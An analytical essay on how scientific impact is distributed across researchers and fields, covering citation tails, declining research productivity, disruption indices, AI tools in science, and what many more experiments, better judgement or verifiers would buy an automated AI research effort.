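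Peak disruption was higher when researchers had spent longer on fewer papers. Papers from a busy peak year, however, collected more citations. Perhaps people have their most original ideas when they concentrate on one problem, in which case a career spent maximising output would contain fewer of them. But a hard problem can also slow publication, so the low output may be a result of the original work. The statistical models explained only 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in peak disruption in computer science, and less in physics. A paper with very few references can also get a high disruption score just because there is little earlier work for others to cite alongside it.

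### How small advantages multiply

The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, had an explanation for why researchers differ so much. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. He suggested that publishing a paper requires a series of separate skills. The blog Dynamic Ecology, in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, lists the eight he named:

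- thinking of a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write up
- writing adequately
- learning from criticism
- being determined enough to submit the paper
- persisting with any changes the journal wants

If a paper must clear all eight hurdles, a person's rate of publishing is proportional to the product of their chances of clearing each one. Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at one step publishes 1.5 times as much. The same advantage at two steps gives 2.25 times as much, at four steps about 5 times, and at all eight nearly 26 times (1.5⁸). A researcher can therefore publish far more than average without being extraordinary at any one step. But few people will be that good at everything. If the skills are independent and half of all researchers are above average at each, only one in 256 is even slightly above average at all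 eight.

Multiplication also explains the lognormal shape. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution.

Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, tried to estimate how many factors there are. He assumed that a person's level of each skill is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The most productive person should then publish 2ⁿ times the average, where n is the number of skills. At the Los Alamos laboratory, 161 men had published 258 papers in four years, or 1.6 each. Three skills would give a maximum of about 13 papers, and the resulting curve fitted the data closely. Three skills also fitted all of Shockley's publication data.

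With three skills, a 50 per cent advantage in each makes someone only 3.4 times as productive, far less than 26 times. But if people differ less in each skill than Zener assumed, it takes more skills than he counted to produce the same spread.

Shockley's account concerns output, but a similar process could produce differences in Q. It could also explain why a researcher with uneven skills can be very unproductive alone yet very useful in a team. An AI system that writes excellent code but rarely recognises a worthwhile result would achieve little by itself. It might achieve a great deal with a person who can recognise such results.

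### Is Q really ability?

A lognormal distribution can also arise without any differences in skill if each success makes further success more likely, because advantages then multiply over time instead of across skills.

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as an ability, but they acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or institution. They checked the influence of co-authors and found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to a scientist's Q, and that the model still worked when they divided the credit for each paper among its authors. A famous laboratory could still raise someone's Q by supplying good collaborators one after another. Wang, who co-wrote the study, was more cautious in Kellogg Insight's *Why a Scientist’s Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner* (2016), saying that a high Q doesn't necessarily mean someone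 is a better researcher, only that they are better at turning a topic into a paper that gets attention.

*Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020) argues that Q is closer to a talent for marketing. The study of physicists had ranked scientists by several measures and found that Q identified Nobel laureates best. Simkin estimated from the published graphs that the sample of about 2,900 scientists included 25 laureates. Only five of the laureates were among the 25 scientists with the highest Q, which gives a correlation of 0.19.

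But a random group of 25 would contain a laureate only about one time in five. Five laureates is more than twenty times the expected number, so Q is informative even though the correlation is low. Much of Simkin's other evidence comes from the arts, such as the finding that the number of ratings a book has on Goodreads has almost no correlation with its average rating. That is weak evidence about physics, where other researchers have to be able to use a result.

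The Nobel Prize also provides a rough test of whether Q is mostly reputation, because it makes a scientist much more famous almost overnight. If it is, laureates' papers should have more impact after the prize. Li and colleagues found that the average impact of their papers was 11 per cent lower in the year after the prize than in the year before, and took until the fourth year to recover. The number of papers hardly changed. This counts against the reputation theory, but not decisively. Future laureates are usually famous already, so the prize may add little to their reputation. Many also moved to new topics after winning, which could have hidden any benefit from fame. The move may even explain the fall in impact, if part of a scientist's Q is knowledge of one subject.

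Open-source software provides a test outside academia. Ibrahim and Zaki studied people who publish software packages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They measured a package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. Among about 14,000 careers, the biggest hit came at an almost random point, slightly more often near the beginning.

Ibrahim and Zaki then looked at why one person's projects tend to have similar impact. If the cause is a permanent trait, projects far apart in a career should be as similar in impact as neighbouring ones. If one success temporarily makes another more likely, the similarity should fade with distance. In their main analysis, the permanent part accounted for only about a fifth of the similarity. But the data on dependencies had a gap of more than two years, and other ways of handling the gap raised that share to a third or even to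 all of the similarity. They don't call the permanent part ability, because it also includes visibility and position on the platform.

The same study compared the importance of the permanent part before and after ChatGPT appeared. It grew slightly among 421 people who were active both before 2020 and after 2022, but it had grown nearly as much in an earlier group as its members aged. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect, and nobody knows which of the 421 people used AI.

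The difference between ability and position matters for automated research because copying an AI model copies its skills but not anyone's laboratory, contacts or fame. If position makes up much of Q, human researchers differ less in skill than their citations suggest, and a machine with mediocre skills would need to improve less to match the best of them.

### How many attempts make up for a lower Q

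Random timing supports the idea that machines could succeed through quantity. If scientists don't have to work their way up to their best paper, a thousand attempts made in parallel might do about as well as a thousand made in sequence, and machines can work in parallel much more easily than people. But the scientists had years of training before their first paper, and hot streaks suggest that some successes depend on the work just before them.

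But the size of the successes depends on Q. Take a typical physicist, with a Q of 2.5, and a machine that draws from the same distribution of luck with a lower Q. The fitted values imply that to have as many hits as the physicist, the machine would need this many times the physicist's output:

| What counts as a hit | Machine with half the Q | Machine with a quarter of the Q |
|---|---|---|
| 20 citations or more | 4 times | 28 times |
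| 100 citations or more | 12 times | 250 times |

A machine that makes a hundred times as many attempts would beat the physicist in three of these four cases and lose in the fourth, where its attempts are weakest and the threshold is highest. The figures in the bottom row are the least reliable because they depend on the exact shape of the distribution among its rarest values. They also depend on luck being independent from one attempt to the next, which it won't be if many copies of one model keep producing the same idea.

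## What whole fields gained from producing more

A physicist who writes twice as many papers barely affects other physicists, but if all physicists did so, they would compete for the same readers and might use up the easy discoveries sooner. Hits could therefore rise in proportion to output when one scientist produces more, but much more slowly when the whole field does. An AI company that ran a hundred times as many experiments would be more like the field, because its experiments would make up much of the research in its area.

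### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared how fast several technologies improved with how much research went into them. They use this definition:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If a technology improves by 2 per cent a year with 1,000 researchers and still improves by 2 per cent a year with 4,000, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

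The best-known case is the computer chip, where the number of transistors has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so research productivity halved about once a decade. In farming, American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew at a steady or slowing rate between 1969 and 2009, while research on these crops grew at least threefold, and more than 25-fold by some measures.

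For medicines, Bloom and colleagues count new drugs instead of using a growth rate. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort grew about ninefold while new drugs per researcher fell to about a fifth of their 1970 level, so the number of new drugs a year less than doubled. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes the same rise in the effort needed across varied domains, though the "mostly" in its title allows for exceptions.

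Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether steady percentage growth is the right benchmark. Doubling a 1971 chip with 2,300 transistors added 2,300, while doubling a chip with 10 billion adds 10 billion. Counted in transistors, each researcher now adds over 200,000 times as much as in 1971. But people usually measure AI progress in percentages too, for example by how quickly the compute needed for a given score halves, so Bloom's percentage benchmark is the relevant one here. The objection doesn't apply to the drug figures, which are simple counts.

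Productivity may have fallen because people find the easiest ideas first, or because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The figures can't separate these explanations, because research effort grew as the technologies matured. The difference would matter to a company that suddenly ran a hundred times as many experiments, because duplication would reduce its productivity immediately, while easy ideas would run out only as it found them. People who model AI progress have to assume how strong these diminishing returns are.

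### Too many papers to read

Another problem with crowding is that nobody has time to read everything. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that this can keep researchers attached to their field's old ideas.

Overloaded referees can't consider each new paper on its merits, so they judge it by its relation to well-known papers. Authors respond by tying their work to those papers and avoiding ideas that don't fit. New ideas also interfere with each other. A good paper normally becomes known gradually, as a few people cite it and their readers look it up, but this process may stop early if hundreds of other papers appear in the meantime. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. When grains fall slowly, one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides disrupt each other.

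They tested the theory on 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1 per cent received 8.6 per cent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent received 16.7 per cent, and the share of the least cited half fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

The ranking of the 50 most cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 for fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those publishing 100,000. Some of this difference may arise because the top papers in a large field get more citations, which would make their order steadier even if readers had unlimited time. A paper with five citations one year can easily get three or eight the next and change places,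 whereas one with 500 will probably stay close to 500.

Papers also became famous faster in larger fields. Among papers from 1980 that ever reached the top 0.1 per cent, the fitted line gives a typical time to get there of nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. In large fields, a paper usually seems to become famous quickly or not at all. "Long short-term memory" is an exception, because most of its citations came more than a decade after publication.

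Large fields tend to be old, so age might explain what looks like an effect of size. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, acknowledge that a young field may explore many directions, settle on a fruitful one, and grow because of it. They still found an effect of size after allowing for time. Veteran researchers also cited the famous papers more often in years when their field published more. That fits overload better than the idea that researchers in each generation cite what they learned as students.

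Even so, a field can keep citing the same papers while making discoveries. The most cited article in molecular biology, a 1976 paper on a method for measuring small amounts of protein, has held first place every year since 1982, yet few people would say the field has stopped making discoveries since then.

### Are new papers less disruptive?

The disruption score is an attempt to measure whether new papers change a field's direction. It uses three counts of later papers: A is the number that cite a paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. The score is

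D = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

and runs from −1 to 1. If eight later papers cite only the paper, four cite both and eight cite only its references, the score is (8 − 4)/20, or 0.2. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62 after five years, because later biologists mostly had no use for the earlier models.

In Chu and Evans's data, larger fields had a smaller share of highly disruptive papers, meaning those that scored above a fixed threshold. Multiplying that share by the number of papers gives the number of hits:

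| Papers published a year | Share that are highly disruptive | Highly disruptive papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field that publishes a hundred times as much therefore gets about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. If the equal-odds baseline applied to fields, it would get about a hundred times as many.

A more famous and bleaker study, published in *Nature* in 2023 by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, reported that the average disruption score of papers fell steeply between 1945 and 2010. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) puts the fall at around 90 per cent. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about constant while total output grew enormously, so the extra papers seem to have brought no extra breakthroughs of this kind.

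However, the score has a serious weakness. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, it can't count any later paper as citing those references, so B and C are both zero. All 12 citations to the paper in the example would then count under A, and its score would rise from 0.2 to 1.

Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Nature* in August 2026 that such errors explain much of the decline. According to The Economist, they found that about 970,000 papers scored 1 in the original analysis, most of which appeared to have no references. When they checked a random sample, 93 per cent of the papers did have references. The errors were more common in older work, which made the past look more disruptive than it was. Holst's university in Brussels, VUB (2026), says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. The article's title makes a weaker claim, that errors in the data can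 "partially" drive the decline.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answer that the critics used a worse database than the commercial one behind the original study. Of the sampled papers, 48 were in both databases, and the commercial one had correct references for 45 of them. About a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. When Park and colleagues excluded every paper without references, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. INSEAD, Park's business school, compares the remaining decline to the difference in score between a typical paper and a Nobel laureate's.

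But the remaining decline is much smaller than the one that made headlines. In 2023, Park and colleagues reported that the average score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Using their critics' adjustment, they later estimated a fall of 0.082. Missing references may not explain the whole difference, because the later estimate also adjusts for changes in how people cite.

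Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that growth in citations biases the index. As reference lists get longer, later papers that cite a given paper are more likely to cite some of its references too, which lowers its score even if science hasn't changed. The Economist reports that in their reanalysis, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

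On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. Three of its five authors also wrote the disputed study, so the count is hardly neutral. But some of the evidence does not depend on citations. For example, an analysis of the text of American patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The list also includes an exception in AI, where research papers became more disruptive after 2014, although patents became less so. The field was growing very quickly in that period, so size alone can't explain the overall decline.

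The share of disruptive work has probably fallen, though by less than the 2023 study reported. It is less clear how the number of disruptive works has changed. A 2025 study in Wu's list, by Li and others, covered 41 million papers and found that the number of highly disruptive ones was stable over six decades. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of disruptive patents had increased since 1980, particularly after 2008. If the critics are right that the share barely changed, the number of disruptive papers must have grown almost as fast as output.

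### Scientists who adopted AI

All this evidence comes from decades in which funding, team sizes and publishing habits also changed. The arrival of AI tools is closer to an experiment, because some scientists' output rose within months while others' did not.

*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) examined about two million preprints and used word patterns to detect abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. It treated a scientist's first such abstract as the point when they adopted language models, then compared adopters' output before and after that point with the output of similar scientists who had not adopted them. Adopters posted about a third more papers on the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over half more on the servers for biology and the social sciences. The increase was as high as 89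 per cent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, perhaps because they gained most from help with English.

The study also looked at writing quality. Among papers apparently written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Good prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, and referees lost that sign just as they had more papers to judge.

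The comparison doesn't fully solve the selection problem. A scientist with three finished projects to write up has a good reason to start using a chatbot, and would have posted more papers that year anyway. Scientists who post more papers also give the detector more chances to classify them as adopters.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. A language model identified research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, with AI defined to include machine-learning methods much older than ChatGPT. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many per paper.

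AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics scientists collectively studied, as measured from the papers' text, and with 22 per cent less engagement among scientists. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, where it automates existing lines of work more than it opens new ones.

Selection probably explains much of the threefold difference in output. Scientists who use AI may have larger laboratories, more money or more ambition. The difference is also several times larger than the increase Kusumegi and colleagues found when they followed the same people over time, although the two studies cover different tools. The narrowing of topics could also be partly due to selection, if people who already work on data-rich topics are more likely to find AI useful. And a narrowing of 4.63 per cent is a small loss if those topics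 are where the most progress is possible.

Some of the new output is clearly worth little. With a public health dataset that has hundreds of variables, an author can produce paper after paper by checking whether some variable is associated with some disease. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study by Spick and colleagues of papers based on 36 such datasets. They forecast the number of papers from trends before 2023 and compared it with the number published up to 2025. The result suggests that the surge in formulaic papers may be systematic, AI-assisted and accelerating.

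Theoretical computer science has a similar problem with papers on much more important questions. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026 its public list for 2027 had 1,665, even though the organisers had limited each author to five submissions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors must now submit a video of one of them explaining the work. If each paper needs three reviews, the committee has to find about 2,600 more reviews than before. Many of the additional papers may be good, and a proof checker can verify their theorems, but someone still has to decide which results matter.

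### Would an AI company have the same problem?

A company that reads its own experiments could avoid much of this. It needs no referees, its agents can search every result, and a researcher who sees something promising can repeat the test the same day instead of waiting years for others to notice. If the company has a verifier, nobody has to look through the failed experiments, however many there are. The physicist Stephen Hsu, in a blog post about Chu and Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS, 2021), makes an exception for new tools that a small laboratory can easily validate. These can spread fast even in a crowded field, as deep learning did.

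The argument is weaker for ideas that are hard to verify. If a new method does worse on small models but might do better on large ones, someone has to decide whether to pay for the large test. A company can afford few such tests, just as readers in a public field have time for few papers. People or agents sorting thousands of candidates may well favour those that resemble past successes. The agents also learned from a public literature that concentrates on famous papers, and copies of one model are likely to duplicate each other's ideas.

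In a study of 143,000 AI researchers, cited by Wu and colleagues, Jurowetzki and others found that those who moved from universities to companies went on to publish less disruptive work. This is hard to interpret because companies may have kept the most valuable results secret, in which case the published papers are a poor measure of what these researchers achieved.

Better internal communication would also do little about ideas getting harder to find. Chip makers could read their own experiments too, and they could verify progress reliably by counting the transistors on a chip. They still came to need 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the transistor count at the same pace.

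## How skewed impact is, and what more attempts can buy

Chip makers would have needed more and more researchers even if ideas had stayed just as plentiful, because the best of a thousand attempts is harder to beat than the best of ten. How much harder depends on the tail of the distribution, and researchers have measured tails most carefully in citation data.

### How heavy is the tail?

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared fields with very different citation rates. A paper with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for all the fields nearly coincided. The shared distribution was lognormal, with a variance of 1.3 for the logarithm. In such a distribution, the top 1 per cent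 of papers get about 12 per cent of all citations and the top fifth get about 62 per cent.

*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) checked this on a large scale. Many fields had similar citation distributions, but there were too many exceptions to claim that one curve fits all of science. Citations in statistics and data science may be more unequal than in most fields. In *StatCite* (2026), a dataset of that literature, the top fifth of articles hold about 80 per cent of the citations, counting only citations from other articles in the dataset.

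The main alternative to the lognormal is the power law, in which the share of papers with more than x citations is proportional to 1/xᵃ. (Published exponents are usually a + 1, because they describe the density of the distribution.) *How Popular is Your Paper?*, an early study of 783,339 papers published in 1981, estimated a at about 2 for highly cited papers. At that value, doubling the citation threshold leaves a quarter as many papers, whether it rises from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Under a lognormal, each doubling leaves a smaller fraction than the last. On Radicchi's curve, one in seven of the papers with more than 10 times the average citations also have more than 20 times, but only one in 22 of those above 100 times are also above 200 times.

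The difference matters to anyone who plans to make far more attempts than people ever have. The table shows how many times better the best attempt typically becomes with each hundredfold increase:

| Increase in attempts | Power law, a = 2 | Power law, a = 3.7 | Lognormal, variance 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000 | 10 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

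Under a power law, each hundredfold increase in attempts multiplies the impact of the best result by the same factor, whereas under a lognormal that factor shrinks each time. But the power law's exponent matters at least as much as the type of curve. With an exponent of 3.7, the first hundredfold increase yields only half the gain it would under the lognormal.

*Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014) tested the power law on 2.2 million articles in 27 fields. The power law failed in 13 of them, including computer science and mathematics. In the other 14, a was between 2.2 and 3.7, higher than in the early studies, and most of the alternative curves usually fitted about as well. *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years* (Thelwall and Wilson, 2015) looked at articles from a single year in each of 20 subjects and ruled out the pure power law even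 for the tail. The lognormal fitted best in some subjects, and a modified power law in others.

Early researchers may have seen power laws because they pooled papers that were not comparable. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so mixing papers from several years fattens the tail. *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022) reviews the evidence and concludes that the lognormal is the most reasonable assumption and that heavier tails probably come from such mixtures. The two curves are also easy to confuse. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) fits a power law to the tail of a lognormal distribution, and the fit is close until the last few points.

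Unfortunately, these curves fit worst among the biggest hits. *Scientometric engineering* (2021) finds that a lognormal fits citations better than a power law on arXiv, the server where AI researchers post most of their papers, but that neither curve fits the top one paper in 100,000 or so. Physics seems to have a heavier tail than other fields. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, studied 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s and found that a power law with a = 2.15 fitted much better than a lognormal. It described 99.955 per cent of the papers. The other papers, fewer than 200, had even more citations than the power law predicts. Once a paper had 1,000 to 1,500 citations, its count seemed to enter runaway growth.

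Runaway citations are probably a poor guide to the value of experiments, because a method that cuts a company's compute use by 20 per cent does so however many people have heard of it. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) warns against treating a good fit as evidence for any particular mechanism. For AI research, a lognormal tail seems a safer guess than a power law with a low exponent.

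### Hits, the best attempt and new records

People who ask what more attempts would achieve may want many successes, one very good success, or a steady supply of improvements on the best known result. These grow at very different rates. Suppose that attempts are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being a hit:

| Attempts | Expected hits | Best attempt, normal distribution (standard deviations above average) | Best attempt, power law with a = 2 (relative to 10 attempts) | Expected records |
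|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.54 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.51 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.24 | 10 | 7.5 |

The average number of hits above a fixed bar is proportional to the number of attempts, whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of a hit, expects one hit but has a 37 per cent chance of getting none.

The best attempt improves much more slowly. With a normal distribution, even ten billion attempts would bring the best to about 6.4 standard deviations above average, less than twice as far as a thousand attempts would. With a power law, the best attempt grows as n^(1/a), where n is the number of attempts, so when a = 2, a hundred times as many attempts make the best one ten times as good. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the normal figures for 10 and 100 attempts, and the figure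 for 1,000 comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

The number of records, meaning attempts that beat every earlier one, also grows slowly. The tenth attempt has a one in ten chance of being a record, because any of the ten is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records in ten attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9. This sum grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of attempts, regardless of the shape of the distribution.

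A researcher who defines a hit as a method that beats the best known result is counting records. Each record raises the bar for the next, so the hit rate must fall as attempts accumulate. The thousandth independent attempt has only a one in a thousand chance of being a hit. The equal-odds baseline therefore can't hold under this definition.

However, AI researchers don't make independent attempts. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a public competition to train GPT-2 to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, competitors have set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. It would take about 10³³ independent attempts to produce that many records. The competitors needed far fewer because each could start from the fastest existing code and change something.

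Building on earlier results can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose changes to a program have normally distributed effects, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 changes to the original program would improve it by 3.24 on average. Ten rounds of 100 changes, each starting from the winner of the last round, would improve it by 10 × 2.51, or about 25. In practice the later rounds would gain less as the easy improvements ran out. Still, a company with enough compute for 1,000 experiments should be reluctant to run them all at once.

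### Choosing one idea to test

To know which attempt was best, someone has to measure all of them. Measuring an idea that may work only in large models can require a full-size training run. A company may be able to afford only one such run, and then it has to rely on somebody's judgement to choose which idea to test.

Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true values of the ideas, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect foresight. Suppose both follow normal distributions. An idea that scores two standard deviations above average will, on average, really be only 2r standard deviations above average, because part of its high score comes from the judge's errors. If the company tests the idea with the highest score, its expected gain over a random idea is

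gain = r × (best of n)

A weak judge with r = 0.3 who chooses among 1,000 ideas gains 0.3 × 3.24, or 0.97 standard deviations. A better judge with r = 0.6 who chooses among ten ideas gains 0.6 × 1.54, or 0.92. So doubling r makes up for nearly all of a hundredfold difference in the number of ideas. If the better judge also had 1,000 ideas, the gain would be 1.94, and the weak judge would need more than ten billion ideas to match it. Researchers have begun to measure how accurately people and AI systems judge ideas.

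Even when the value of ideas has a heavy tail, the weak judge needs far more ideas to match the better judge. If values are lognormal with the same spread as citations, and the judges' scores correlate with the logarithm of value, the weak judge choosing from 1,000 ideas and the better judge choosing from ten both typically pick an idea about three times as valuable as the median one.

Drug companies may have learned this at great expense. Scannell and Bosley (2016) note in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a target has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

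Scannell and Bosley model drug development as a series of tests, such as trying a compound on cells and then on animals, each imperfectly correlated with success in patients. When good candidates are rare, a drop of 0.1 in that correlation can cancel a tenfold or even a hundredfold increase in the number of candidates screened. The formula above gives a similar result. For a judge choosing among 1,000 ideas, raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as increasing the number of ideas to about 70,000.

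They suggest that the average quality of the tests has fallen. Where an animal model predicted well, companies used it to find good drugs and then had little reason to keep working on that disease, so the remaining diseases are those with poor models. This is a hypothesis, since companies rarely measure directly how well their models predict, and the rising costs may have other causes too. AI research faces a similar risk. Experiments on small models take little compute, but if they poorly predict what happens at full size, running many more of them will help less than finding a better small experiment.

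### Testing more than one

Now suppose that the judge ranks 1,000 ideas and the company can test the top k accurately and keep the best. The table gives the expected value of that idea, in standard deviations above the average:

| Ideas tested (k) | No taste (r = 0) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

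Ten tests with the better judge achieve about as much as 100 with the weak one, or about 300 with no judge. Taste therefore saves experiment compute, and it saves the most when each test uses a lot of compute. In the bottom row the company tests everything, so the judge makes no difference.

With a perfect verifier that takes no resources to run, every project falls in the bottom row, where checking more ideas helps much more than predicting which are good. Someone with perfect foresight but only ten ideas would gain 1.54, less than half as much as a system that has no foresight but checks a thousand.

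A flawed verifier is more dangerous when it is easy to run, because it allows a bigger search, which is more likely to find the flaw. Suppose one program in a thousand gets a perfect score by exploiting a bug in the benchmark. With ten attempts, there is a 1 per cent chance that such a program wins. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 such a win is nearly certain.

Most companies can run more than one test but have no free verifier, so they have to decide how many tests are worth paying for. Dahan and Mendelson (2001) study this problem in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* for new products, where a developer can test several designs but will sell only the most profitable. The best number of tests depends on the cost of each test and on the scale and shape of the tail of the profit distribution.

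If the tail is exponential with a scale of s dollars, the best of n designs improves by s × ln n, and the nth test adds about s/n. If each test costs c dollars, the developer should stop after s/c tests, having spent s dollars in total. If tests become 100 times cheaper, the developer should run 100 times as many and spend the same amount. With a heavier tail, such as a power law with a = 2, it would be worth running 10,000 times as many tests and spending 100 times as much.

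But few developers know what the tail of their profit distribution looks like before they start, and AI companies don't know this about their experimental results either. The calculation also assumes all the tests run in parallel. A team that tests one design at a time can learn from each result and stop early if it finds something good.

### A thousand similar ideas

Copies of one AI model tend to propose similar ideas, which makes large numbers of them less useful. Let c now stand for the correlation between the true values of any two ideas in a batch. The part of their value that they share raises or lowers the whole batch together, so nobody can gain from it by choosing within the batch. Only the rest varies from idea to idea, and it has a standard deviation of √(1 − c). The gain from picking the best idea shrinks by the same factor:

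| Correlation between ideas (c) | Gain from the best of 1,000 | Number of independent ideas with the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 4 |

A thousand ideas with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about as much as four independent ones. A company might therefore gain more by making its agents disagree than by running more of them.

Similarity between attempts doesn't change the expected number of hits, but it makes them cluster. Most batches contain none, and a few contain many versions of the same discovery. The company can then count many hits even though it has learned only one thing.

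Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a company can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar researcher would get insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers would hardly help, because they would all get the same two insights. Real researchers' insights don't overlap this completely, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a note, so a second very good researcher would probably add something. The example fits identical copies of an AI model better than it fits people.

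### Economic growth as a search

Economists have used the mathematics of records to explain economic growth. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) asks why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of researchers rose sixfold. In Kortum's model, researchers draw new production techniques at random from a fixed distribution and can patent a technique only if it beats the best one so far.

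Patents are therefore records. Suppose researchers have made a million draws for some product and make 40,000 more this year. Each has about a one in a million chance of being a record, so they can expect 0.04 patents. Once they have made two million draws, they need 80,000 a year to expect the same 0.04. A steady flow of patents thus requires steadily more research.

That steady flow produces steady percentage growth in productivity only if each patent improves on the last by the same percentage on average, which requires a power-law tail. The growth rate of productivity is then 1/a times that of the total number of draws, so if draws grow by 4 per cent a year and a = 2, productivity grows by 2 per cent a year.

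In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, Kortum (1994) explains two simplifying assumptions in the model. Researchers can't concentrate on products where little has been tried, and discoveries don't make later ideas better. Kortum did not think such spillovers were unimportant. The second assumption fits AI research particularly badly, because a discovery there can improve the system that does the next round of searching.

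*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) shows that growth doesn't need a power law if ideas are combinations of other ideas. Ten ingredients, each either in or out, make 1,024 possible recipes, and 20 make over a million. If the number of ingredients grows at a steady rate, the number of recipes grows so fast that the quality of the best one also grows at a steady rate, even if recipe quality has a thin tail, such as the normal distribution's. With a lognormal tail, growth would keep accelerating.

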